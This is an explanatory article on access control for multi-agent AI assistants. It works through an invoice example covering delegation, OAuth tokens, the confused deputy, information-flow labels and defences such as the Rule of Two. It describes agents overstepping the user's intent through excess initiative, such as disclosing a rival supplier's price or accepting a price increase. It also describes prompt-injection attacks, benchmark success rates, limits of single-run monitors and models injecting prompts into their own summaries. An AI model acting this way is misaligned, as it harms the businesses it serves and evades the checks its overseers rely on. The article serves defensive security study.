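An option in OpenAI's SDK can replace the entire earlier transcript with a single assistant message that summarises it, according to OpenAI's SDK reference. The clerk's request, Acme's emails and the ledger entries then all have the assistant role, which normally marks the model's own output. The summary may still state who wrote what, but the message roles no longer show it. OpenAI turned this option on by default in version 0.6.0 and off again in 0.7.0, according to the release notes in *pypi openai-agents 0.7.0*. The same program could therefore give its second agent a differently labelled history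 after an SDK update.

A2A has a similar problem when the agents belong to different companies. In Ghumare's sample, the client's message has the role "user" even though another program may have written it. If the remote harness keeps that role when it builds its model's context, the model will treat a message from another company's agent as if it came from its user.

### A request that looks like the user's

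Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a second model, called a classifier, approves or blocks many of Claude's actions in place of the user. The classifier judges these actions partly by what the user has asked for. Inside a subagent, however, the orchestrator's instruction replaces the user message, so tasks "look fully authorized".

For example, suppose the assistant decides that requesting a new invoice is the quickest way to deal with Acme's late invoice, and tells a subagent to ask Acme to cancel the original. The assistant's context shows that the clerk never mentioned cancelling anything, but in the subagent's context, cancelling the invoice is simply the request. The subagent can therefore follow its instructions and still do something the clerk never agreed to.

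An orchestrator can pass on only the authority it has. If the clerk hasn't agreed to cancelling the invoice, the orchestrator can't authorize a subagent to cancel it. But the subagent, and anyone who reviews only its context, may not have the text that shows what the clerk agreed to.

Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the orchestrator delegates the task, while the task is still recognisable as an agent's choice. The classifier can then block the delegation. It runs again when the subagent finishes, because the subagent may have read a prompt injection. This second check covers everything the subagent did, but it can only add a warning to the report. Anthropic has published error rates for the classifier, but not separate ones for these two checks.

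The report also reaches Claude with a label that marks any instructions or claims of approval in it as coming from the subagent and carrying no authority from the user. Claude might still act on them, since the label is only text, but any resulting tool call has to pass the session's permission checks.

Muruaga's stricter design treats all natural-language instructions as data, including messages from subagents, and takes permission only from a signed record maintained by software outside the model. An orchestrator could ask a subagent for anything, but the request would not give the subagent new rights.

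### The letter to Acme, written by a subagent

Suppose the finance department has put invoice 4417 on hold because Acme charges more than a competitor called Birch. The assistant is now an orchestrator, and its instructions include the rule against telling one supplier another's prices. It starts a writing subagent with this task:

```
Write to Acme and explain why invoice 4417 is on hold.

Ledger rows:
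Acme    4417   200 valves   £9.40 each   on hold: price above Birch
Birch   2093   200 valves   £8.10 each   paid
```

The subagent would probably write that Acme charges £9.40 for a valve that Birch sells for £8.10. This answer is accurate and helpful, but it breaks the company's rule. A capable model might guess that Birch's price is confidential, but the company shouldn't have to rely on that guess.

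A better task would be:

```
Task: Draft a letter asking Acme to review the price on invoice 4417.
      Return the draft. Do not send it.
The clerk's request: "Find out why the invoice from Acme is late
      and write to Acme about it."
Added by the orchestrator: asking Acme to review the price.
Facts, from Acme's ledger account: 200 valves at £9.40 each,
      on hold for a price check.
Restriction, from company rules: Do not mention other suppliers
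      or their prices.
If something is missing: Ask the orchestrator.
```

The most important change is that Birch's row is gone. A subagent that never receives the price, and has no tool to look it up, cannot disclose it. The restriction still helps if the subagent can find prices elsewhere, such as in old emails. The task also separates the clerk's words from the orchestrator's addition, which a single user message would mix. Returning a draft lets the orchestrator, which has the rule, check the letter before it goes out.

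The orchestrator wrote all of this text, though, and the subagent can't verify it. The orchestrator might misquote the clerk or omit the restriction next time. A safer harness would copy the clerk's message and the company's rules into every delegated task. The developer should also withhold the email tool from the subagent, so that the restriction holds even if the model ignores "Do not send it."

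Passing on more history might not have prevented the original mistake. With a full transfer in OpenAI's SDK, the letter writer would have received Birch's price from the history, but not the rule in the assistant's instructions. A fork in Claude Code would have received both, but it would still have had to follow the rule with the price in its context.

### When splitting the work is worth it

Delegation keeps the main agent's context smaller because a subagent can, for example, read forty emails and return one paragraph. Independent subtasks can also run at the same time, in which case the work takes as long as the slowest one. Each agent may need fewer tools, which helps because models choose less accurately from long lists.

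The main security benefit is separation of duties. The agent that reads strangers' emails doesn't need a tool for sending email, and the agent that writes to Acme doesn't need the ledger. A malicious email could then influence the letter only through the first agent's report, and the developer can restrict what that report contains.

When one agent hands work to another, a restriction can be lost without causing an error. A new subagent may need time to gather context that the main agent already has, and extra agents can use more tokens. Agents that can message one another may exchange information that nobody planned for them to share. If the final result is wrong, somebody has to work out which agent introduced the mistake, although OpenAI's SDK records handoffs alongside model and tool calls.

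OpenAI recommends starting with one agent where possible, because splitting too early adds prompts, traces and points that need approval without necessarily improving the result. It recommends several agents for independent, bounded tasks and a single agent when each step depends on the one before. OpenAI also states that separate contexts improve performance, but it gives no measurement. Its advice to start with one agent is somewhat more convincing, because the company would sell more tokens if customers used more agents.

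By these criteria, the Acme task is a poor candidate for delegation. The letter depends on the ledger entry, which depends on the invoice number in the email, so little can run in parallel. The company's best reason to split the task would be to keep other suppliers' prices from the agent that writes to Acme. Splitting it achieves this only if the orchestrator or the harness removes those prices before the handoff.

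## Whose authority does an agent use when it calls a tool?

The ledger doesn't receive the clerk's request, so it applies the permissions of the credential sent with the query. That credential is usually also the ledger's only evidence of who wanted the query.

### Three credentials the assistant could present

The harness could use the clerk's own token, as if the clerk had logged in. The assistant then can't do anything the clerk couldn't do, but the ledger can't distinguish the two. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this impersonation. If the assistant sends a letter the clerk never wanted, the mail system's log will show the clerk as the sender. *Who's Minding the Agent?*, from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives a similar example, in which an agent with a person's credentials makes unauthorized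 changes to a live system and the logs implicate that person.

A service account belongs to software instead of a person. If every clerk's assistant uses the same one, the ledger's log shows that a program made the query but not which clerk it was for. The account also needs enough permissions for all its users, so a clerk may be able to do things through the assistant that they could not do directly. CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) describes a scenario in which a prompt injection leads an invoice agent using a shared account to alter supplier records and start fraudulent payments.

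The remaining option, which Jones and colleagues call delegation, is a token issued for this agent to use on this clerk's behalf. The token identifies both parties, so the ledger can check each one's permissions and record both names.

| Credential | Whose permissions apply | What the ledger can tell | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's own token | The clerk's | Whose account made the query | Whether the clerk or a program made it |
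| A shared service account | The account's | That software with this account made the query | Which user it was for, or which agent made it if several share the account |
| A delegated token | Both, if the ledger checks both | Which agent made the query, and for which user | Whether the user asked for this query |

The gap in the last row applies to all three credentials.

### The confused deputy

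Mixing a program's permissions with its user's caused trouble long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

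The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. One user gave the compiler that name as the file for its debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler was a deputy with authority from two sources. Its programmers meant it to write statistics under its own licence and debugging output under the user's authority, but it had no way to indicate which authority a request relied on. Security researchers call authority *ambient* when it applies to whatever a program requests without the program having to select it.

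Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found problems with each. The compiler could have refused names in SYSX, but users with legitimate access might want to write output there. It could have refused (SYSX)BILL, but that was not the only sensitive file. Tymshare then added an operation that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. When Hardy last counted, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

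Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that identifies an object and gives its holder the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct output there, and the compiler would not have to check file names. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* show a modern equivalent in which a launcher opens the debugging file and passes the compiler the open file instead of the file's name.

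Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* proves that capability systems are fundamentally different from systems that list who may access what. It also gives the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks for programs written in a formal language.

### When the deputy is a language model

Suppose the assistant uses a service account that can change suppliers' payment details, which the clerk cannot do. The clerk asks it to update Acme's bank account number, and the finance system allows the change because the service account has permission. This is the same as Hardy's case, and it doesn't require a prompt injection. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post from a security-tool vendor, predicts that agents will create many more such deputies and recommends capabilities as the remedy.

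The analogy is weaker in other respects. At Tymshare the trouble came from a user of the compiler, but an agent can also end up serving someone who has no account, since anyone can email the shared inbox.

The compiler's code also wrote statistics in one place and debugging output in another, so a programmer could assign an authority to each. A programmer can't do the same for a model's call to `send_email`, because the call may result from the clerk's request, a sentence in Acme's email or both, and nobody can reliably determine which. If the model had to choose which authority to use, the email could influence that choice too. The harness can choose instead, but only by a general rule, such as using the clerk's delegated token for every call in the clerk's session.

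Capabilities would help with the bank account, because the clerk has no capability for payment details to pass on. They would not help if Acme's email led the assistant to accept a price increase in the letter it was writing, because the assistant needs the capability to write to Acme and would be sending the letter to the right recipient. The nearest equivalent at Tymshare would be a compiler that wrote to the correct file but produced different output because of a comment in the source code.

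*Authorization Security Considerations* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for an MCP server that connects many clients to an outside service. Attackers with stolen authorization codes can use such a server to obtain tokens without the user's consent. A server that presents one fixed identity to the outside service for all its clients must therefore get the user's consent for each newly registered client.

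### Delegated access, step by step

OAuth 2.0 is the usual way to give software limited access to someone's data without sharing a password. In the Acme task it could work like this:

1. The harness asks the company's authorization server for access to the ledger. It lists the scopes it needs, such as `ledger:read`. A scope is a named permission whose exact meaning depends on the service.
2. The clerk logs in and approves the request.
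3. The authorization server issues an access token that covers those scopes for a limited time.
4. The harness sends the token with each ledger query.
5. The ledger's server checks the token and its own rules before it answers.

The Agentic AI Foundation stresses that the server holding the data validates tokens but does not issue them. The server also confirms that each token is meant for it and enforces the token's scopes and any local policy.

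The model never needs to see the token. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, would prohibit giving the model access to credentials. A prompt injection then could not make the model disclose them, but it could still lead the model to request a call for which the harness supplies the token.

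Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. MCP limits the damage this can cause by tying each token to one service, called its *audience*. The client must name the server it intends to use, a requirement already in the June 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and the server must reject tokens issued for any other service. But if the authorization server doesn't support this feature, the token may not be tied to a particular service.

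The July 2026 revision also requires clients to check which authorization server a response came from. Without this check, an attacker who controls one authorization server could get the client to send that server a code or token issued by another. According to Model Context Protocol, this attack is more common with MCP because one client typically connects to many servers.

MCP forbids a server to forward the token it received from a client to another service. Suppose the ledger's server has to check with the company's payments service whether a transfer has gone out. If it forwarded the assistant's token, the payments service would hold a working token for the ledger, and anyone who stole that token could use the ledger too. The payments service would also have to accept tokens meant for other services, so anyone who had obtained such a token elsewhere could get in. The ledger's server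 must use a separate token for the payments service.

**Exchanging one token for another.** RFC 8693 provides a way to get that separate token. The ledger's server sends the authorization server a *subject token*, which represents the person the request is for, and an *actor token*, which represents the party that will act. It can also specify the target service and the scopes it wants. The new token might contain:

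```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "exp": 1796472060,
  "scope": "payments:read",
  "sub": "clerk@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "ledger-server",
    "act": { "sub": "supplier-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the issuer, `aud` the only intended recipient, and `exp` the token's expiry time. The clerk is the subject (`sub`). The outer `act` identifies the current actor, the ledger's server, and the inner `act` identifies the assistant, which acted before the server. The `may_act` field can specify in advance who is allowed to act for the subject. Without an actor token, the exchange can only produce impersonation.

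The standard treats the earlier actors in this record as "informational only", and the payments service must not consider them when it decides whether to allow a request. It can log that the assistant was involved, but it cannot refuse the request for that reason.

Exchanging a token does not guarantee narrower access either. Jones and colleagues say the new token may have a narrower scope, but they leave that decision to the authorization server. They also note that the exchange does not tightly link the old token to the new one, so cancelling the clerk's token may leave the payments token working until it expires. CoSAI recommends that organisations cancel all later delegations when they cancel an earlier one, which requires additional software.

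### Only what everyone allows

When an agent acts for a user, it should have only the permissions that the user, the agent and the task all allow. If *U* is the set of actions the clerk may take, *S* the set the assistant's service account may take and *T* the set the task calls for, the effective permission is

*E* = *U* ∩ *S* ∩ *T*.

For the Acme task, the sets could look like this:

| Action | Clerk (*U*) | Service account (*S*) | Task (*T*) | Allowed (*E*) |
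|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read emails from Acme | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read Acme's ledger account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write to Acme | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read Birch's ledger account | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Look up a delivery in the warehouse system | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Change payment details | No | Yes | No | No |

So *E* = {read emails from Acme, read Acme's ledger account, write to Acme}. If the ledger and the other systems checked only the service account, the assistant could also read Birch's account and change payment details. With the clerk's own token, it could still read Birch's account but not change payment details.

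If the clerk asked the assistant to change Acme's bank account number, that action would be in both *T* and *S*, but not in *E*, because it isn't in *U*. The rule also has a drawback, since the assistant can't do the warehouse lookup until an administrator extends the service account's permissions.

When the assistant delegates, the same calculation applies to the subagent. If *E*ᵢ₋₁ is what the delegating agent may do and *R*ᵢ is what the subagent's role allows, then

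*E*ᵢ = *E*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *R*ᵢ, and therefore *E*ᵢ ⊆ *E*ᵢ₋₁.

In this task, a subagent whose role lets it read any supplier's ledger account could read only Acme's. It could not change payment details even if its role allowed that, because a later intersection cannot restore an action that an earlier one removed. Under CoSAI's version of the rule, scope should narrow with each delegation and must never exceed what the delegating party can effectively do.

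Some system has to compute the intersection of the agent's and the user's permissions, and one that receives only a service account lacks the information to do so. CoSAI gives an example rule for a payments service that receives the names of both the agent and the user. The rule allows a payment only if the agent has the invoice-agent role, the user is an accounts payable analyst, and the payment meets conditions such as an amount of no more than 5,000.

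The rule also needs an exception. Tymshare's users presumably had no right to write to the statistics file, so a strict intersection would have stopped the compiler from collecting statistics. An agent may likewise need to write to an audit log that its user must not be able to edit. CoSAI therefore separates an agent's own rights from those it exercises for somebody else. The safest design uses the agent's own rights only for actions that fixed code initiates, such as writing the log entry, because the confused deputy problem would recur if the model could choose when to use them.

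### What *Bounded Agents* built and tested

*Bounded Agents* (August 2026) turns the intersection rule into working software. In Muruaga's design, a gateway outside the model checks every tool call against a signed record of the session. The record contains the permitted resources (*R*), types of action (*A*) and classes of data (*D*), as well as a list of forbidden combinations of actions (*X*). At each handoff, the software combines the delegating agent's scope with the scope for the new agent's role:

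*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

Permissions can therefore only shrink, and prohibitions can only accumulate.

The record also contains budgets, such as limits on the number of handoffs and irreversible actions. One budget covers "blast radius": each resource has a score from 0 to 1 for the damage its misuse could contribute. A new agent inherits the total the chain has already used. If the limit is 1.0 and the assistant has used 0.7, a subagent can reach only resources that score 0.3 or less. Without this inheritance, the assistant could get a fresh budget by delegating. Muruaga proves that the resources an agent can reach are always a subset of those its delegator could reach. The two sets may be equal, so whether access becomes narrower in practice depends on the roles an operator defines.

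The gateway allows a call only if it passes six checks:

1. The acting agent has a verifiable identity in the chain.
2. The action is within the scope and budgets, and does not complete a forbidden combination.
3. The call belongs to this task and the current version of the policy.
4. If the action has a high impact score, it has a single-use approval for that exact action.
5. The evidence log is available to record it.
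6. The action fits the purpose declared at the start of the session, if there is one.

Muruaga supplied the attacker's tool call directly to test the gateway without relying on the model to resist manipulation. In AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, the attacker's call came after the agent's first legitimate call. The evaluation covered 609 pairs of tasks and attacks. InjecAgent, another benchmark, provided 1,054 prepared cases.

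| Benchmark and attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm through one action | 100% | 60.4% |

These are strong results against data theft, but they provide little evidence about the intersection rule, because the gateway mostly stopped data theft by forbidding combinations of actions. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list of forbidden combinations, 39.9% of InjecAgent's data thefts succeeded. The evidence for narrowing along a chain is the proof and 99 test scenarios with two to eight handoffs, all of which had the expected result. The proof has not been checked by computer, and passing the scenarios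 mainly shows that the software follows its own specification.

The protection also made the agent less useful. Across 949 pairs of tasks and attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 13.9 percentage points fewer of the users' tasks when the gateway refused everything that needed approval, and 8.6 points fewer when the test simulated a person granting those approvals. In the banking tasks, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% when the gateway refused everything that needed approval.

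All the benchmarks are synthetic, and the attacks inserted into AgentDojo did not adapt to the gateway's refusals. A separate set of adaptive attacks came from Muruaga rather than outside testers. Progent, which also enforces rules outside the model, also stopped every attack in a matched comparison, with similar task completion. The experiments therefore support enforcing rules outside the model more than Muruaga's particular design.

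### Agents from other organisations

Inside one company, a single authorization server can have records of the clerk, the assistant and the ledger. This stops working when an agent from the translation firm needs a document from the company's file store, because the company has no employee record for that agent and may never have dealt with it.

CoSAI describes two ways a company can handle requests from outside agents. It can register the agents in advance, which gives strong guarantees but takes effort for every new partner. Or it can verify a signed, short-lived credential with each request and give unknown agents only limited access, such as read-only access. For delegation between customers of a shared service, CoSAI would require explicit authorization from both customers, with a signed statement of its scope and duration.

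The IETF drafts mostly combine existing standards. Kasselman and colleagues, whose employers include OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running program with its own identifier and short-lived credentials. They advise against fixed API keys, which do not convey identity and are hard to replace. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines identity across domains, evidence of user consent and delegation through several agents. One draft in the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* handles a chain of organisations by repeating the same protocol at every boundary.

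McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications do not define a consistent way to represent actors, the parties acting on someone else's behalf, across different types of token. The translation firm might therefore issue a valid token that the company's software misreads. The drafts by Kasselman, Xue and McGuinness are individual proposals that the IETF has not approved as standards.

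NIST is at an earlier stage with agents. The February concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply identity standards to agents, and invited comments until 2 April. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing that still describes the project as planned. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, which are relevant to agents but not specific to them. In October, Booth (2026) added *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* to the agency's series of blog posts on agent identity.

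### Did anyone ask for this?

Suppose all of this works, and the assistant writes to Acme with a valid delegated token. The token names the clerk and the assistant, it is meant for the mail system, and *E* includes writing to Acme. The clerk asked for a letter about a late invoice, but the assistant's letter accepts a price increase because an email from Acme asked for confirmation. Every identity check passes, even though the clerk never agreed to a new price.

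Stronger proof of identity would not change this. For agents that need higher assurance, CoSAI recommends checking that the code and model match an approved, signed version. The check can detect a substituted model, but the approved model can still follow the instructions in Acme's email.

More specific permissions would help. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can describe a particular operation, so a token could cover one letter to Acme about invoice 4417. But something has to turn the clerk's sentence into that description. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen in a planning step before the agent requests access, but treat the method as out of scope for their draft. If a model writes the description after reading the inbox, Acme's email could influence the permissions, but before reading it, the model may not know which invoice or action the task will involve.

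*Bounded Agents* sets the declared purpose before the session starts, and its remaining failures show that a purpose is hard to describe precisely enough. Of the 18 AgentDojo attacks that succeeded despite the gateway, 14 used the same type of action as the user's task. Twelve of those created calendar events, which the gateway classed as writing, like the legitimate work. The direct-harm attacks that got through in InjecAgent were also single actions within the agent's scope. Checks on each call's arguments could stop some of these attacks, but only if the checking software has a record of what the user wanted.

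## How can permitted steps add up to something nobody permitted?

The calendar attacks on Muruaga's gateway succeeded because a single call could do harm while staying within the agent's scope. Several calls can also do harm together when none of them would do any alone. Chu calls this semantic privilege escalation. Ordinary privilege escalation means gaining rights that a system did not grant, usually through a flaw in its software. In the semantic kind the software need not have a flaw, and the agent uses only rights that it already holds. Chu's definition has two conditions:

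effect(*a*ᵢ) is authorised for every *i* from 1 to *n*, but

effect(*a*₁ ∘ *a*₂ ∘ … ∘ *a*ₙ) exceeds the intended scope.

Here *n* is the number of tool calls in the sequence, and *a*ᵢ is the *i*th call. The effect of a call is everything that changes because of it, including what other people learn. The symbol ∘ joins calls made one after another, so later calls can use the results of earlier ones. The intended scope, or the agent's authority, is what the principal has agreed to.

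Steps can have an effect together that none of them has alone. Reading a price from the ledger brings it into the agent's context, and sending a letter delivers text to a supplier. The price reaches the supplier only if the agent does both, in that order.

### Three permitted calls and a disclosure

Suppose the finance department has put invoice 4417 on hold and noted the reason in Acme's ledger entry: "200 valves at £9.40 each. On hold: Birch charges £8.10." The assistant makes three tool calls, and the harness checks each one.

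| Call | What the check finds | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the inbox for messages from Acme | The clerk may read the inbox, and the task requires it | Allow | The invoice number enters the context |
| 2. Look up invoice 4417 in Acme's ledger account | The clerk may read this account, and the task requires it | Allow | Both suppliers' prices enter the context |
| 3. Send a letter to Acme | The clerk may write to Acme, and the task requires it | Allow | Acme learns Birch's price |

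Every call is in *E*, the set of actions that the clerk, the service account and the task all allow. The assistant didn't open Birch's account. But the company forbids telling one supplier another's prices, so the three calls together exceed the assistant's authority.

The letter in the third call contains the price, but a check on that call can examine only the letter. A filter for other suppliers' names would catch a letter that mentions Birch, but not one that says "We could approve this invoice at £8.10 a valve", since £8.10 could just as well be what Acme charged last year. The number is confidential because it came from a note about Birch, which arrived in the second call. Strictly, then, this case fits Chu's definition only if "authorised" means that a check on the call by itself would pass it.

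According to *AGATE* (2026), a combination of legitimate operations can cross a protected boundary, depending on their order, arguments and authorization. There is some evidence that this matters in real software. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities (83%) appeared only when several tools ran. The testers had designed their method to find multi-tool faults, so this share is probably higher than a neutral search would give.

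### Confidentiality and integrity labels

Labeling data in two ways makes it easier to see what went wrong. A confidentiality label records who may learn the data, which helps show when confidential data reaches a less trusted place. An integrity label records whether the data's source is trusted, which helps show when untrusted text influences a privileged action.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this long-established method to agents. In its simplest form each label has two values, and a mixture takes the stricter value of its parts. Text that draws on anything confidential is confidential, and text that draws on anything untrusted is untrusted. The labels in the Acme task would develop like this:

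| Text | Its own labels | Labels of the context so far |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's request | Not confidential, trusted | Not confidential, trusted |
| Acme's emails | Not confidential from Acme, untrusted | Not confidential, untrusted |
| The ledger entry, written by finance staff | Confidential, trusted | Confidential, untrusted |
| The letter | Takes both labels from the context | Confidential, untrusted |

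The letter's confidentiality label is a reason not to send it to Acme. Its integrity label shows that an outsider's words may have affected what the assistant wrote. In this run the influence was harmless, because the email only supplied an invoice number. If the sender had asked how Acme's price compared with other suppliers' prices, the integrity label would have been the same, because it records only that influence was possible. Nearly every useful run of this assistant would have this label.

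A finer confidentiality label lists the permitted readers. When two pieces of data mix, only people on both lists may read the result, so Costa and colleagues combine the lists by intersection. The company's staff and Acme may know Acme's price, and the staff and Birch may know Birch's:

{staff, Acme} ∩ {staff, Birch} = {staff}

Acme is not in the result, so a system that enforced the label would stop the letter however the assistant worded it. It would also stop a letter that mentioned only Acme's own price, because both prices were in the context and the software cannot determine which of them the model used. Any system that enforces such labels needs a way to reduce these unnecessary blocks.

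The less trusted place can also be inside the company. Schneider and colleagues describe a database tool that handles confidential data and a planning tool approved only for ordinary internal data. If an agent passes the database's results to the planning tool, confidential data ends up under weaker access controls than the company requires.

Most work on attacks concerns the integrity label. According to Chu, most agents put tool results into the context without marking them as less trusted than the user's instructions. Chu calls this principal trust inversion and argues that it explains every documented attack on tool use in a survey of 116 papers. This claim rests on one person's coding of the papers and covers only attacks. Marking Acme's emails as untrusted would not stop a helpful assistant from quoting Birch's price when nobody asked for it.

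### Leaks that a single run cannot show

A choice can also reveal confidential information that never appears in the output. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that arranges a team meeting. The assistant is allowed to tell others when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times.

An assistant could run twice with the same free slots in the user's calendar. In the first run, a busy slot contains an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In the second, the busy slot contains a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offers are acceptable, and the assistant doesn't mention an interview in either. But if the offer depends on why the slot is busy, someone who knows the assistant's habits could learn something about the interview from the offer.

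In simplified notation, let *D*(*t*) be the information in run *t* that the purpose allows to affect the message (here, which slots are free), and let *α*(*t*) be the part of the message that matters to the policy (here, which slots the assistant offers). For any two runs *t* and *t*′ with the same request, Pandey and colleagues require that

if *D*(*t*) = *D*(*t*′), then *α*(*t*) = *α*(*t*′).

This condition requires runs to agree with each other, so a single run cannot violate it. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore cannot detect any violation, however capable its model is. To detect violations, it has to compare runs or accept some false alarms. For example, it could block every offer once the assistant has read the reasons in the calendar, but then the assistant couldn't arrange meetings at all. Withholding those reasons from the part of the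 system that writes the offer would prevent the leak without having to detect it.

Pandey and colleagues then had nine language models judge such a pair of runs step by step, in 30 trials each. Eight never blocked a step, and Kimi K2.6 blocked one in 3 of 30 trials, close to its rate on a harmless control (1 in 30). When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak every time and Llama 4 Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30 trials. The failure on single runs was expected from the proof, so it is more informative that most of the models could recognise the leak once they had both runs.

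None of this shows that agents often leak this way. Pandey and colleagues found no such leak in 80 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which offered the same slots whatever the hidden reason was. Their result about what a monitor can guarantee applies whether or not the agent leaks.

### Ten tools, 720 triples

If approving each tool separately isn't enough, a reviewer might try to approve combinations. With *n* tools there are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of distinct tools and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) ordered triples. Order matters because an agent can disclose a price by reading the ledger and then writing to Acme, but not by doing the two in reverse.

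| Tools | Separate reviews | Ordered pairs | Ordered triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 720 |
| 32 | 32 | 992 | 29,760 |

These numbers don't account for an agent calling the same tool twice, or for the difference between a ledger query for Acme and one for Birch. Runs may also involve dozens of calls, not three.

Approving every pair of tools does not guarantee that three can be used together either. Schneider and colleagues show this with three tools and three network zones. The first tool may run in zones A and B, the second in B and C, and the third in A and C. Each pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three, so a session that uses them together must break at least one tool's zone rule.

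A computer can easily check these combinations if each tool has a machine-readable policy. Schneider and colleagues tried this with 32 tools under 16 policies. Their stricter setting, which keeps data classifications apart, ruled out 79.2% of policy pairs and 95.5% of triples. A looser setting ruled out 42.5% and 60.5%. In both settings, the email tool could not share a session with a tool under any other policy, so neither would have allowed the Acme assistant.

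The percentages depend on how that catalogue classifies its tools, and the evaluation did not measure how many of the refused combinations would have done harm. Schneider and colleagues argue that the caution is justified because people can notice and correct a wrongly blocked task, whereas nobody can undo a disclosure. That argument is fair for Birch's price, but it is less persuasive if the blocked tasks include most of what the company wanted an agent for. A workable review has to consider what data the tools carry during a particular task, not only how many tools there are.

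### Four causes, of which one requires an attacker

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. Each of them could produce the letter with Birch's price.

| Cause | How it could happen in the Acme task | Does it need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Excess initiative | The assistant quotes the lower price because this may persuade Acme to match it | No |
| Honest mistake | The assistant takes £8.10 for a price that Acme itself once charged | No |
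| Prompt injection | Text in an email leads the assistant to include other suppliers' prices | Yes |
| Misaligned model | The model has a goal of its own, and sending the price serves it | No, although an attacker could have tampered with its training |

Anthropic had examples of the first two from its own testing and tuned its classifier to them. Excess initiative is hard to spot because the agent is trying to help, and its reasoning looks like ordinary problem-solving. In an honest mistake, the agent often misjudges how much its action will affect, for example by assuming that a shared resource is set aside for testing.

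Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see the fourth cause in practice, though evidence from OpenAI complicates this a little. Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes six reports from OpenAI in 2026 on unexpected or concerning behaviour in its models. In one, models in training wrote prompt injections to themselves in the summaries that replace a long context. This is evidence of odd behaviour in training, but it does not show an agent with a goal of its own in a customer's systems.

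The calls can be identical in all four rows, so a control that blocks the letter works whatever the cause. Anthropic's defence relies on this. A control aimed at one cause stops fewer cases. Even a perfect detector of prompt injections would not stop the cases in the other three rows, and Costa and colleagues note that a model's mistakes can have similar consequences even when all the data is trusted.

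### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

One well-known rule of thumb assesses a whole set of tools at once. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The Acme assistant has all three, through the ledger, the inbox and the email tool.

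Willison advises people who connect tools themselves to avoid the combination, because nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection reliably. The supplier of one tool can't do much to help, since it doesn't control which other tools the user connects. A tool that only loads web pages can also send data to an outside server in its requests, even though its name may suggest that it only reads.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

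- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes deleting a record as well as sending a message. Meta also allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another during a session if the switch breaks the path from untrusted input to harm. For example, an agent could research something on the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

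The company could satisfy the rule in three ways:

| Property removed | How the assistant would work | Does this stop the disclosure of Birch's price? |
|---|---|---|
| A | The clerk supplies the invoice number, and the assistant does not read Acme's emails | No, if the assistant includes the price on its own initiative |
| B | The assistant has no access to the ledger | Yes, but it probably can't find out why the invoice is late |
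| C | The assistant drafts the letter, and the clerk sends it | Only if the clerk notices the price |

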